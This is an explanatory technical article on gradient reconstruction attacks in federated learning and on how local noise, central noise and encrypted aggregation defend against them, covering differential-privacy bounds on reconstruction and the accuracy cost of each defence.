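# Local noise, central noise and encrypted aggregation as defences against gradient reconstruction: protection and accuracy cost

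## How a model update can reveal training examples, and who gets to see it

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data held by many separate parties, called clients, which may be hospitals, banks or phones. Each client keeps its data, works out how the model should change to fit that data better, and sends only that change, called an update, to a central server. The server adds the updates together and sends back an improved model. Hospitals have trained models on patient data this way, and developers have used it to improve text prediction on phones.

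A client computes its model update from its data, and someone who reads the update can sometimes reconstruct the photographs or sentences in that data. This is called gradient reconstruction, or gradient inversion. For some years, many engineers thought the data was protected well enough because updates contain only numbers. There are three main defences. Clients can add random noise to their updates before sending them (local noise), the server can add noise to the total (central noise), or clients can encrypt their updates so that the server adds up numbers it cannot read (encrypted aggregation, of which homomorphic encryption is one form). Comparing these defences requires knowing what an update reveals and who can see it.

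### One round of training

Fernandez-de-Retana, Zulaika and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Privacy*, divide a round of training into four steps. The server chooses some of the clients and sends them the current model, a long list of numbers called weights. Each client trains the model on its own data. It returns its update. The server combines the updates into an aggregate, usually an average in which clients with more examples count for more, and uses it to produce the next model.

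The client's response in the third step depends on the protocol. In federated SGD, it returns a gradient, which contains one number per weight, the slope of the model's error on the client's examples as that weight changes. The server then moves every weight a small step in the direction that reduces the error, and the learning rate, η, sets the size of the step. In federated averaging, the more common protocol, the client takes several such steps on its own copy of the model and returns either its final weights or their difference from the weights it received.

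With one plain step the distinction hardly matters. The difference is −η times the gradient, so a server that knows η divides and has the gradient back. Perifanis and Pavlidis (2026), in *Federated Art Chase*, a tutorial on attacking a sketch-recognition model, checked this and found zero error between the gradient they derived and the one inside the client. After several steps the server sees only a total,

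−η (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_L),

in which each g is a gradient at slightly different weights, because each step starts where the last one stopped. Momentum and adaptive step sizes blur the relation further. Anyone working backwards from federated averaging therefore has to imitate the client's whole local run.

### Dividing out the input

In the simplest leak, an attacker can calculate a layer's input directly from its gradients. Many networks contain linear layers, which turn an input vector x into an output z = Wx + b, where W holds the weights and b the biases. Each neuron in the layer has its own row of weights w and its own bias. During training, the chain rule gives each neuron an error signal e, the slope of the model's error with respect to that neuron's output. The gradient for the neuron's weights is e times x, and the gradient for its bias is e, so dividing the first by the second gives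 x.

Suppose the input is an image of two pixels with brightness 0.2 and 0.9, and the error signal is 0.5. The client sends gradients of (0.10, 0.45) for the weights and 0.5 for the bias. Dividing the weight gradients by the bias gradient gives the original pixels, (0.2, 0.9). This requires neither the weights nor the label. If the client instead sends the parameter changes after one step with learning rate η = 0.01, the values are (−0.0010, −0.0045) and −0.0050, and the division gives the same result because the learning rate cancels.

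Phong, Aono and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy-Preserving Deep Learning via Additively Homomorphic Encryption*, had already warned of leaks to the server and proposed encryption to prevent them. Geiping, Bauermeister and colleagues (2020), in *Inverting Gradients*, credited that group with the proof that gradients reveal the input to a single neuron or layer. They extended it to stacks of linear layers with biases, provided only that each layer has at least one neuron whose error signal is not zero.

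The recovered x is the input to that layer. In most image classifiers the linear layer comes last, so the division yields the network's internal representation of the image, and recovering the pixels takes more work. The last layer does reveal the label, however. Its error signal for each class is the probability the model gave that class, minus one if the class is correct. Only the correct class has a negative signal, so with a single example the signs of the bias gradients identify the label. Language models reveal similar information in their input layer. They keep a row of weights for every word or word fragment, and if the model uses separate tables for input and output, only the rows for words in the training text receive a gradient in the input table. The attack in *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning* (Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues, 2026)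 starts by extracting this list of words, which is possible even when the gradients of many clients are added together.

Division stops working cleanly once two examples share a gradient. Add a second image with pixels 0.8 and 0.1 and an error signal of 0.3:

| | Input x | Error signal | Weight gradient | Bias gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First example | (0.2, 0.9) | 0.5 | (0.10, 0.45) | 0.5 |
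| Second example | (0.8, 0.1) | 0.3 | (0.24, 0.03) | 0.3 |
| Average that the client sends | | | (0.17, 0.24) | 0.4 |

The ratio is now (0.425, 0.6), which is an average of the two images, weighted 0.625 and 0.375 in proportion to their error signals. Infinitely many other pairs of images would give the same result. If the second error signal were −0.3, the ratio would be (−0.7, 2.1), which is not a valid pair of brightnesses.

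Attackers often exploit an exception. Many networks switch a neuron off when its output would be negative. A neuron that is off for the second image receives no error signal from it, so the ratio is exactly the first image. A wide layer has thousands of neurons, and an attacker needs only one that a single example switched on.

The same arithmetic applies to the first layer under federated averaging. If a client takes ten plain gradient steps on one image, each step adds a multiple of the same x, so the division still returns x. If the client takes those steps on ten different images, the division again returns a weighted average. Mixing the examples is what hides them here, and the number of steps matters much less.

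### Guessing an input and correcting the guess

Where division fails, attackers use gradient matching. The attacker has the model that the client started from and the gradient that the client sent. They choose a trial input, often random noise, and compute the gradient it produces in that model. They then adjust each pixel to bring this gradient closer to the client's, and repeat. Most versions also penalise unnatural-looking images, such as those with abrupt jumps between neighbouring pixels. Different inputs can produce nearly the same gradient, so a close match does not prove that the reconstruction is right. Perifanis and Pavlidis, working only from an update to a classifier's last layer, cut the mismatch almost a thousandfold but still got generic drawings of the right class that looked little like the client's own.

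Zhu, Liu and Han (2019) introduced the method in *Deep Leakage from Gradients*. They adjusted guessed data to minimise the squared distance between its gradient and the shared one, and recovered small images almost pixel for pixel, as well as most of the wording of sentences given to BERT, a language model. Their image networks were easier to attack because the weights were random and smooth activations replaced the usual ReLUs, as the method needs second derivatives. Batches were harder to reconstruct, since eight images can come out in any of 8! orders and nothing steers the optimiser towards one. Updating one guessed image at a time avoided this problem, but larger batches needed more iterations.

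Geiping and colleagues applied the attack to more ordinary networks. They argued that the length of a gradient mostly reflects how well trained the model is, while its direction carries the information about the input, so they compared only directions. On a trained ResNet, a standard image network, the older objective produced reconstructions with a PSNR (a measure of image fidelity, where higher is better) of 6.9 decibels, against about 14 for the new one. On the small untrained network of the 2019 paper, the older objective did better, scoring 46 to the new one's 18. They also recovered recognisable photographs from a trained 152-layer network, though not every image could be recovered, and a photograph of a black swan leaked almost nothing. Geiping's group wrote partly to refute the claim, made by the designers of an earlier federated system, that the "ephemeral and focused nature" of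 updates protects privacy.

Researchers disagree about how well these results apply to real training. Huang, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Gradient Inversion Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning*, found that the 2020 attack assumed access to the labels and to the private batch's mean and variance at each normalisation layer, neither of which a client has to share. Without the mean and variance, the attack no longer produced a recognisable high-resolution photograph. The effect of local steps is also disputed. Geiping's group could still reconstruct an image after 100 local steps, but only for one image and an untrained network. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared many attacks in *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning* and concluded that federated averaging, as practised, already offers some resistance to gradient matching.

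### Who might try it

Carletti, Foggia and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 107 publications and found that the attacker is nearly always the server. The mildest version is the honest-but-curious server, which runs the protocol as written but keeps and analyses the updates it receives. *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) describes this as the assumption behind most deployed systems. Such a server usually has more information than the update alone. It knows the model it sent out, often knows the learning rate, and needs each client's number of examples to weight the average. It may also hold public data that resembles the client's.

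A malicious server might alter the model, the choice of participants or the protocol itself to learn more. If it can pick the architecture, Geiping and colleagues call the attack nearly trivial, because the server can put a linear layer first and recover the input by dividing that layer's weight gradients by its bias gradients. They also showed a subtler change, swapping two rows of the final layer so that the model confuses two classes, which produces large and informative gradients. *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning* (2026) describes attacks in which the server sets the weights or biases of the first layer, where the attacker needs only one neuron per example. According to the survey *Dealing Doubt* (2024), larger batches and aggregation generally defeat an honest-but-curious server, while malicious attacks can scale to batches of any size.

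It is less clear whether clients would notice such tampering. Guo's group considers it easy to detect and therefore impractical. Carletti and colleagues disagree, pointing to newer attacks whose changes to the model are hard to spot. The optimistic view also depends on clients checking the models they receive, which Guo's group lists among the things users should add.

The attacker can also be another client. The server sends the model out before and after a round, and under plain averaging the difference between the two versions, divided by −η, is the average gradient G. Shrikanth and colleagues write what remains after a client removes its own share as

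R = (cG − own gradient) / (c − 1),

where c is the number of clients. With many clients, R is a blend of strangers' data. With two, it is the other client's gradient. Suppose the two images in the table belonged to two clients. The second client doubles the average, subtracts its own (0.24, 0.03) and 0.3, gets (0.10, 0.45) and 0.5, and divides to find (0.2, 0.9). This depends on seeing two successive models. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) grants a client only the messages of the rounds it takes part in, so a phone that the server picks now and then would often see just the combined change over many rounds.

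Finally, an outsider may have access only to the finished model. Someone who has partly broken into a device may only be able to query the model, while someone with full control can read its weights. Neither sees any updates, and recovering training images from a finished deep network is generally hard without extra information. However, an eavesdropper on the connection between client and server can read the same updates as the server if the connection is not encrypted.

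### What each defence leaves readable

The client adds local noise to its update before sending it. Encrypted aggregation protects updates on the way to the server and lets the server sum them without being able to read them. Central noise is added after the updates are summed and before the new model is sent out. Both kinds of noise are usually meant to provide differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change the probability of any result.

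Where the noise is added determines whom the client has to trust. NIST's *Threat Models for Differential Privacy* explains that hackers who break into a server that adds central noise find everything people sent it, but under local noise they find only noisy data.

| Defence | Individual updates | Aggregate of a round | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Server, without noise | Server, and clients that see two successive models, without noise | Everyone who receives it, without noise |
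| Local noise | Server, with each client's noise | Server and those clients, with all clients' noise | Everyone who receives it, with noise |
| Central noise | Server, without noise | Server, without noise; those clients, with the server's noise | Everyone who receives it, with noise |
| Encrypted aggregation | Nobody but the sender | Whoever can decrypt it, without noise | Everyone who receives it decrypted, without noise |

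Who can read the aggregate depends on the scheme. In secure aggregation, where the clients' secret masks cancel out in the sum, the server reads the total, and Huang and colleagues note that it can run a reconstruction attack on that total. Yıldırım, Kaya and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Homomorphic Encryption and Differential Privacy in Federated Learning for Model Inspection*, compare three schemes that use homomorphic encryption. In the first, all clients share a secret key and can read the aggregate, but the server cannot unless a client gives it the key. In the second, each client holds part of the key and all must cooperate to decrypt, after which the server and the clients see the new model. The third, POSEIDON, keeps the updates and the model encrypted throughout training, so nobody can read an aggregate. This also makes it hard to tell when to stop training or whether one client's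 bad data is spoiling the model.

In a hybrid called distributed noise, each client adds a small share of noise to its update and then encrypts it, so the full amount of noise appears only in the decrypted sum. The row for distributed noise would match the one for encrypted aggregation, except that the aggregate and the final model would contain noise.

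## What the proofs say about noise and the chance of reconstruction

Random noise in an update makes reconstruction harder, by an amount that depends on the size of the noise and on what the attacker already knows about the data. Differential privacy quantifies the effect of the noise, and in recent years researchers have used this measure to derive upper limits on the chance that an attacker recovers a training example. These limits hold against every attack, including ones not yet invented.

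### The guarantee and the noise behind it

Differential privacy compares two runs of a randomised procedure M, one on a dataset D and one on a dataset D′ that differs from D in one record, or in one person's data. The procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

The privacy budget, ε, limits how much more likely an output can become when a record is included. The limit is 1.11 times as likely at ε = 0.1 and 2,981 times at ε = 8. A second number, δ, allows for rare outputs that break the limit, and a guarantee with δ = 0 is called pure. Hayes, Mahloujifar and Balle (2023) note in *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in DP-SGD* that hiding whether a record was in the data requires an ε of about 1 and a δ no larger than one divided by the number of records.

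Noise can hide a record's influence only if that influence has a limit, and a raw gradient can be arbitrarily long. Clipping sets the limit by replacing a vector v with v / max{1, ‖v‖/C}. With C = 1, the gradient (3, 4), which has length 5, shrinks to (0.6, 0.8), while (0.3, 0.4) stays as it is. In the Gaussian mechanism, the client or server then adds a random number to every coordinate, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σC. The factor σ is the noise multiplier. Guo, Karrer and colleagues (2022), in *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in Private (Deep) Learning*, give the standard formula for a single release:

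ε = 2√(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / σ.

At δ = 10⁻⁵, a budget of 1 therefore requires a σ of about 10. The leading 2 appears because replacing one record with another can change a clipped sum by up to 2C. Training that clips gradients and adds Gaussian noise at every step is called DP-SGD (differentially private stochastic gradient descent).

Each round of federated learning releases new information about the same data, so the privacy budgets accumulate. Blanco-Justicia, Sánchez and colleagues (2022) explain the simplest rule, which is to add the budgets up, in *A Critical Review on the Use (and Misuse) of Differential Privacy*. Under this rule, a hundred rounds at ε = 0.1 give a total ε of 10, and splitting a fixed budget over m releases requires m times as much noise in each. Gaussian noise allows a better rule. Hayes, Mahloujifar and Balle quote the approximation ε ≈ q√(T ln(1/δ))/σ, where T is the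 number of steps and q is the probability that a given record takes part in a step. With the same noise, four times as many steps only double ε, and ε is smaller when records take part less often.

Nothing an attacker computes from M's output can weaken the guarantee. It therefore covers the noisy updates, every model the server builds from them, and the results of any reconstruction software run on either.

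### Which reader, and whose data

The definition leaves M open, and M differs between local and central noise. Under local noise, M is everything one client does to its update before sending it, and the server sees only M's output. The theorem limits what the server can learn whatever model it sent out, because clipping caps the update at length C even if the server has rigged the weights. The same limit therefore applies to a malicious server as to an honest-but-curious one, provided that the client does its own clipping, adds its own noise and counts its own rounds. The counting matters because a server that keeps picking the same client raises T.

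Under central noise, M takes all the clients' updates as input and outputs the noisy aggregate. The same theorem, with the same ε, then limits reconstruction by the other clients and anyone who receives the model, but not by the server. Some designs cover both kinds of recipient. *Federated Learning with Enhanced Privacy via Model Splitting and Random Client Participation* (2025), for example, gives one budget for the noisy update that reaches the server and another for the global model.

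The definition also doesn't specify how D and D′ differ. Under a record-level guarantee they differ in one training example, and under a client-level guarantee they differ in everything one client holds. If a phone holds 100 messages and each has a pure record-level budget of ε = 0.1, the guarantee for all 100 together is only ε = 10. *Improving Parameter-Efficient Federated Learning with Differentially Private Refactorization* (2026) argues that record-level protection may be the wrong kind for networks of thousands or millions of phones, where each client is a person. Client-level protection requires clipping the client's whole contribution and scaling the noise to the clipping bound. For a hospital, the record-level guarantee comes closer to protecting a patient, as long as each patient has only one record.

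The label "local differential privacy" often hides this difference, so two papers can both report it at ε = 8 and give very different guarantees. Under the strict definition, set out in *Differentially Private Federated Learning* (Fu, Hong and colleagues, 2024), any two possible inputs must produce a given output with similar probability. If the input is all the data a client holds, that amounts to client-level protection. Many papers use the label for any noise that clients add. *Threats and Defenses in Federated Learning Life Cycle* (2024) describes it as noise from the participant's side, and *Strategies for Improving Communication Efficiency in Distributed and Federated Learning* (2025) defines it over neighbouring datasets held by one client. With this weaker protection, the server can learn little about any single record, but it may still learn what a client's records have in common,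 for example that a clinic mostly treats one disease. Fu's group also calls it "overly simplistic and inaccurate" to class every system without a trusted central server as local differential privacy, since a hospital or company may have a trusted server of its own.

### From a privacy budget to a chance of reconstruction

*Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries* (Balle, Cherubin and Hayes, 2022) defines an attacker and a reconstruction goal, neither of which is part of the definition of differential privacy. The attacker knows the training algorithm, sees its output and already has every training record except one. The attacker has only prior knowledge of the missing record, which the proof represents as a probability distribution π over what the record might be. The proof assumes an attacker who knows more than any real one is likely to, because a limit on this attacker also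 limits anyone who knows less.

A measure of error ℓ and a threshold η determine what counts as a successful reconstruction. A procedure has (η, γ) reconstruction robustness if no attack gets within error η of the missing record with probability greater than γ. The comparison point is κ, the success chance of the best blind guess, made from prior knowledge alone without looking at M's output:

κ = max over all guesses z₀ of P[ℓ(Z, z₀) ≤ η], with Z drawn from π.

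For a pure guarantee the limit is

γ = κ · e^ε.

If an unrelated record replaces the missing one, the output contains nothing about the real record, so any fixed attack is a blind guess and succeeds with probability at most κ. Putting the real record back can raise the probability of any event by a factor of at most e^ε, so the same attack then succeeds with probability at most κe^ε. Balle, Cherubin and Hayes trace this bound to a 2018 paper on federated learning by Bhowmick, Duchi and colleagues, who derived it for local noise, and point out that it also holds for central noise if the attacker knows the other records.

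Suppose the attacker's best blind guess has a probability κ of one in a million of being right. The bound then limits the chance of reconstruction to 2.7 in a million at ε = 1 and 0.3% at ε = 8. From ε = ln(1/κ), here 13.8, the limit is 1 or more, so the bound guarantees nothing. If the attacker has already narrowed the record down to ten equally likely candidates, the limit is 27% at ε = 1, and the bound guarantees nothing from ε = 2.3 onwards.

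An empty bound does not mean that the attacker wins. Swanberg, Annamalai and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Adversary-Aware Differential Privacy Bounds*, proved a tighter version,

γ = e^ε / (e^ε − 1 + 1/κ),

which never exceeds 1. It follows from treating success as a bet: the guarantee can multiply the attacker's odds by at most e^ε. With ten candidates the blind odds are 1 to 9, and at ε = 1 they become at most 2.7 to 9, or 23%.

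| Budget | κ = 1 in 1,000,000: κ·e^ε | Tighter limit | κ = 1 in 10: κ·e^ε | Tighter limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 1 | 0.00027% | 0.00027% | 27% | 23% |
| ε = 8 | 0.30% | 0.30% | empty | 99.7% |
| ε = 14 | empty | 55% | empty | over 99.99% |

The tighter formula makes little difference for the shortlist, because both formulas allow near-certain identification at a budget of 8. For the one-in-a-million secret, the looser formula gives no meaningful limit on the chance of reconstruction, and the tighter one gives only a weak limit.

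### Gaussian noise over many rounds

Gaussian noise never gives a pure guarantee, because a normal distribution has no upper limit and a very rare draw can be very revealing. Repeating the one-step proof with a δ above zero adds δ to the limit. With δ = 10⁻⁵ and a one-in-a-million secret, the allowance for rare outputs is already ten times the chance of a blind guess. Balle, Cherubin and Hayes therefore used another measure, zero-concentrated differential privacy, which describes Gaussian noise with one number, ρ. If the missing record contributes to every one of T steps, which is the case with full batches, ρ = T/(2σ²). The limit becomes

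γ = exp(−max{0, √ln(1/κ) − √(T/2σ²)}²).

The first square root measures how uncertain the attacker is beforehand, and the second measures how much the noisy releases reveal. When the two are equal, the exponent is zero and the bound rules nothing out. If the attacker starts with a one-in-a-million chance of guessing correctly, the first square root is 3.72. Over 100 rounds, the second is 0.35 at σ = 20, which limits the chance of reconstruction to about 0.001%. At σ = 5 it is 1.41 and the limit is about 0.5%, and at σ = 2 it is 3.54 and the limit is about 97%.

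Hayes, Mahloujifar and Balle obtained a tighter limit by working directly with the distributions of the outputs instead of the summary number ρ. They consider every set of outputs that would occur with probability at most κ if the missing record had not been used, and find the highest probability that any of these sets has when the record is used. That probability is the limit on the chance of reconstruction. With full batches it equals Φ(Φ⁻¹(κ) + √T/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. When each step uses only a random sample of the records, there is no such formula, and they estimate the limit by simulation.

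| Noise multiplier, 100 rounds | ρ | ε at δ = 10⁻⁵ | Limit from ρ | Limit from the distributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 20 | 0.125 | 2.5 | 0.001% | 0.001% |
| σ = 5 | 2 | 12 | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| σ = 2 | 12.5 | 36 | 97% | 60% |

In the middle row, where ε = 12, no attacker can recover the one-in-a-million secret more than about three times in a thousand, even though most practitioners would call that guarantee weak. *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy* (2025) derives the same kind of limit directly from the trade-off between false alarms and missed detections, and extends it to re-identifying people and inferring a single attribute. With enough samples, the 2023 simulation converges to this limit.

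### How near real attacks come to the limit

A limit on the chance of reconstruction could be correct and still far above what any attacker can achieve. Hayes, Mahloujifar and Balle tested this on image classifiers trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs), using two attacks in which the attacker knows all the data except one record. In the older attack, from the 2022 paper, the attacker sees only the finished model. The attacker trains many imitation models, each with a different substitute for the missing record, then trains another network to map a model's weights back to the record. In the newer attack, the attacker sees every noisy gradient and subtracts the gradients of all the known records from each one. This leaves the missing record's gradient plus noise, and the attacker applies gradient matching to these remainders from all the steps at once.

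Over 1,000 images from each dataset, the attack on gradients did better by orders of magnitude at large ε. It began to work well at an ε between 100 and 1,000 on MNIST and between 1,000 and 10,000 on CIFAR-10. A copy counted as near-perfect if its error was smaller than the average distance between an image and its nearest neighbour in the dataset. Under local noise, a server has access to intermediate gradients, so this attacker is more relevant for federated learning, although assuming that it knows every other record is a large assumption.

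That attack ignores prior knowledge. In a second experiment, the attacker also had ten candidate images, one of them the real one. For each candidate, the attack computes the gradient the image would have produced at each step, measures how well it lines up with the noisy remainder, and adds up the scores. It then guesses the candidate with the highest total. The attack almost reached the theoretical limit at ε = 1, 10 and 100 against a network trained on a larger public dataset and then fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, so neither the attack nor the limit can be improved much in that setting. The 2022 limit gave no guarantee at 10 or 100. The fine-tuned models classified 61.9%, 89.1% and 91.3% of test images correctly at the three budgets, against 93.9% without noise, so developers would like to know whether 10 is safe.

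The same paper also shows that ε alone is a poor measure of reconstruction risk. Its experiments fixed the budget at ε = 4 and δ = 10⁻⁵ and the number of steps at 100, then varied the sampling rate q, retuning the noise each time to keep the budget the same. When each step used about 1% of the records, the upper limit on the attack's success with ten candidates was about 20%, and the attack succeeded about 15% of the time. When each step used 99%, the limit was about 35% and the attack reached about 32%. Two systems with the same ε and δ can therefore differ by a factor of about two in how often an attacker picks out the right record. More steps and larger samples generally raised the risk.

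### Is a large budget enough?

Membership inference, finding out whether a record was in the data, requires only one bit of information, while reconstructing a photograph requires thousands. This suggests that a developer who cares only about reconstruction can use far less noise, as several groups have argued.

Guo, Karrer and colleagues started from the observation that practically every private training method needed ε of at least 2 for reasonable accuracy on MNIST. At that budget an attacker can be right about membership 88% of the time, so the membership guarantee is worth little. Often that is harmless. A phone's presence on a network is no secret, but its location is. They therefore put a lower limit on the error of the attacker's estimate. For a single number that lies between 0 and M, the mean squared error is at least

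M² / (4(e^ε − 1)).

If the number is an age between 0 and 100, ε = 2 leaves the attacker with a typical error of nearly 20 years. This formula applies only to attackers whose estimates are right on average, and a sensible attacker shifts the estimate towards common values. The same paper tested a real attack against a second, sharper bound. Some images were reconstructed with less error than that bound allowed, which the paper attributes to the attack's bias. For the high-dimensional data that interests most people, Hayes, Mahloujifar and Balle found that the first bound was very far from what their best attack achieved.

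Balle, Cherubin and Hayes made the argument using κ, the chance that a blind guess lands within η of the record. If the attacker knows only that the record has d numbers and a length of at most 1, κ is at most η^d, which is tiny when d is large. For a 784-pixel digit and η = ½, the bound for pure differential privacy stays informative up to an ε of about 543. Their attack on the finished model failed even at privacy budgets far too large to stop membership inference, and the noise barely reduced accuracy. The argument matters most for local noise, where small budgets reduce accuracy so much that many designs can't use them.

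Critics argue that such budgets give only nominal privacy. Blanco-Justicia, Sánchez and colleagues compare ε = 8 with randomised response, a survey technique in which people sometimes answer a sensitive yes-or-no question falsely so that no single answer is conclusive. A respondent who tells the truth 99.97% of the time satisfies ε = 8. The researchers also cite Cynthia Dwork, a co-inventor of differential privacy, who recommends an ε of at most 1.

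The tighter formula accounts for this disagreement, because the critics are describing a secret with two possible values and the defenders one with an enormous number. When κ is one half, as for an attacker choosing between yes and no, the limit at ε = 8 is 99.97%. When κ is one in a million, the limit at the same ε is 0.3%. Balle, Cherubin and Hayes also proved that, conversely, a procedure must be differentially private if it prevents exact reconstruction, to a strict enough standard, for every possible shortlist of two.

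The difficulty is that the attacker chooses which secret to go after. Hayes, Mahloujifar and Balle give the example of a photo of a car whose owner cares only about the number plate. If the plate has four digits, there are 10,000 possibilities, and the pure bound gives no guarantee for the plate above ε = 9.2. The bound for the whole picture may still hold with ε in the hundreds, but it doesn't protect the plate. Balle, Cherubin and Hayes treat the choice of error measure and threshold as a policy question to settle with the people concerned before training.

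Swanberg's group measured how prior knowledge affects the ε needed to limit an attacker's advantage, which is the gain over a blind guess as a share of the largest possible gain. With δ = 10⁻⁵, they looked for the largest ε that keeps this advantage at or below 5% for the easiest secret of each kind. For a random nine-digit number, ε = 17.8 was enough. Names in a collection of company emails, which a language model can partly guess from the surrounding text, required 2.37. Nine-digit passwords required 0.25, because so many people choose 123456789. At ε = 1, the possible advantage was negligible for a password of middling popularity and 24% for the most popular one. Tests that plant random numbers in training data, a common way to check for leaks, therefore make a system look safer than it is for people whose secrets are easy to guess.

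Their own attack on a small language model, GPT-2, fell well short of the limit at ε = 10. They suspect the main reason is that the attack used only the final model, so it missed whatever the model had memorised early and later forgotten. A server that keeps every round's noisy update does not have this limitation. They also warn that organisations might use bounds like theirs to justify weaker protection, even though the bounds depend on conditions that may not hold, such as the records being independent. If a phone holds ten nearly identical photographs of one document, a guarantee for each photograph guarantees little protection for the document.

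### Where the threshold lies

The 2022 result showed that an attacker with little prior knowledge fails to reconstruct a record when ρ is much smaller than d, the number of values in the record. It left open whether reconstruction succeeds once ρ is larger. *A Sharp Transition in Data Reconstruction under Differential Privacy* (Cairney-Leeming, Bombari and Mondelli, 2026) answered this question for one kind of model.

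The impossibility result covers every private procedure and every attack. If the values in a record behave like independent normal variables, the attacker's squared error is at least exp(−2ρ/d) times the error from always guessing the average. This lower bound is about 82% of that error when ρ is a tenth of d, 14% when ρ equals d, and 0.25% when ρ is three times d.

The matching attack applies to linear regression when the developer adds noise once, to the finished weights. At the best-fitting weights, the gradients of all the records and of a penalty on large weights sum to zero, so an attacker who knows every record but one can compute the missing record's gradient from the known terms. In a linear model that gradient is the record multiplied by a single number, which is also why an attacker can recover the input of a linear layer by division. Noise in the weights makes the reconstruction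 inexact, and for reasonable training settings the error is proportional to d/ρ. On synthetic data and on ImageNet photographs of elephants and pandas, shrunk to different sizes, the attack began to succeed when ρ reached roughly d.

That threshold is very high by ordinary standards. A budget of ε = 8 at δ = 10⁻⁵ corresponds to a ρ of about 1, while a small CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values. But the threshold depends on the effective dimension of the data, which can be much lower. If all the records lie close to a subspace with only s dimensions, and the attacker knows that subspace, projecting the estimate onto it removes most of the noise and keeps the record. The threshold then falls to ρ ≈ s. In a synthetic test with 1,000 values per record, the attack's success depended on s rather than on the number of values. The pattern was similar on CIFAR-10, except that a ten-dimensional subspace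 could not represent the pictures well enough for a good copy, however weak the noise was. Medical measurements, form data and pictures of one kind of object have far fewer effective dimensions than raw values, so a budget that looks safe based on the number of raw values may not be. The proof that reconstruction is possible covers only linear models and an attacker who knows all the other records, limits that do not apply to the proof that it is impossible.

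*From Pixels to Privacy-Sensitive Features* (Bourne and Allison, 2026) gives a lower bound on the average error of any attack, including the biased ones that the 2022 formula left out, without assuming a shape for the data. Bourne and Allison calculate how many bits the whole training run can reveal about one record, using only the noise multiplier and sampling rate, and estimate the attacker's initial uncertainty from a sample of similar data. The bound is a ratio, where 1 means the attacker does no better than guessing the average record. At ε = 8, the bound for pixel error was between 0.68 and 0.75 on four image datasets. On photographs of faces it was still 0.51 at ε = 16, where the model's accuracy was 96.1%, one point below that of a model trained without noise. Measured with a score designed to follow human judgements of similarity, the bound was 0.59.

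A developer can compute this floor before training starts and choose the noise to suit. But the floor describes the average record, and in their tests some individual images were reconstructed more accurately than it implies. These are likely to be unusual images. Guo, Karrer and colleagues had estimated the leakage for each CIFAR-10 image separately and found that typical pictures of a class leaked least, while odd ones that even people find hard to classify leaked most.

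## What the proofs say about the accuracy cost of local and central noise

Noise that hides a training example also hides some of the information used to train the model. The loss in accuracy depends on how much noise remains after the server averages the updates, and far more remains when every client adds its own noise than when noise is added centrally.

### Why local noise is √n times larger

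Let n clients each send an update of d numbers, clipped to length C. Under central noise, the server adds up the updates and then adds one random number with standard deviation σC to each coordinate of the total. Dividing by n turns the total into an average and shrinks the noise too, which leaves a standard deviation per coordinate of

σC / n.

Under local noise, each client must hide its update without relying on anyone else, so each adds noise of standard deviation σC. Independent random numbers partly cancel when the server sums them. Their variances add up to nσ²C², so the noise in the total has standard deviation √n · σC, and dividing by n leaves

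σC / √n.

With σ = 4, a single release has an ε of about 1.2 at δ = 10⁻⁵ if the guarantee covers adding or removing one client, and about 2.4 if it covers swapping one client's update for another. With C = 1, a million parameters and 10,000 clients, the noise in the average has a standard deviation of 0.0004 per coordinate under central noise and 0.04 under local noise. A vector of d independent random numbers has a length of about √d times their standard deviation, and √d is 1,000 here, so the noise vector has a length of about 0.4 under central noise and 40 under local noise. The true average has a length of at most 1 because no clipped update is longer than that, and it is usually much shorter because the clients' updates point in different directions.

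To bring the local noise down to 0.4, the server would need 10,000 times as many clients, or 100 million. In general, local noise needs n² clients to match the error of central noise with n clients.

| Clients | Length of central noise | Length of local noise |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40 | 400 |
| 10,000 | 0.4 | 40 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.004 | 4 |
| 100,000,000 | 0.00004 | 0.4 |

Central noise also reduces accuracy. With 100 clients, the noise vector is 40 times as long as the longest possible average update. At the same clipping limit, a model with 100 times as many parameters has a noise vector ten times as long.

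Training for more rounds does not make up for the accuracy lost to local noise. Over T rounds, the sum of updates that point the same way grows in proportion to T, while the sum of independent noise grows only in proportion to √T. But every round uses up privacy budget, so clients must raise σ in proportion to √T to keep the total fixed, which cancels the gain. A larger pool of clients does help, because each one takes part in fewer rounds.

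The gap is much smaller for a few hospitals that want record-level protection. Each hospital clips the gradient of every record and adds noise once to the sum over its m records. The noise in the joint average is then σC/(m√n), compared with σC/(mn) if a trusted server added it. With ten hospitals of 10,000 records each, and the other numbers as before, the noise vectors have lengths of 0.13 and 0.04, which differ by a factor of √10. So a good result for ten hospitals does not show that local noise would work for phones, where the guarantee has to cover everything one person holds.

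### Could a cleverer mechanism close the gap?

Duchi, Jordan and Wainwright proved limits on accuracy that hold for every locally private way of randomising the data, so the limits apply even if Gaussian noise is a poor way to hide an update. They published these results in *Local Privacy, Data Processing Inequalities, and Minimax Rates* (2013) and developed them further in *Minimax Optimal Procedures for Locally Private Estimation* (2016). They calculated the error that remains for the least favourable data when both the randomisation and the method of combining the messages are the best possible.

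For vectors of length at most r, the plain average of n samples has a squared error of at most r²/n. Under strict local differential privacy with a budget of at most 1, the smallest achievable error is, up to a constant factor,

r² · min{1, d / (nε²)}.

Privacy therefore cuts the effective number of clients from n to ε²n/d. With 10,000 clients, a million parameters and ε = 1, the effective number is 0.01. The formula then gives an error of r², which is the largest error a server could make by ignoring every message and guessing zero.

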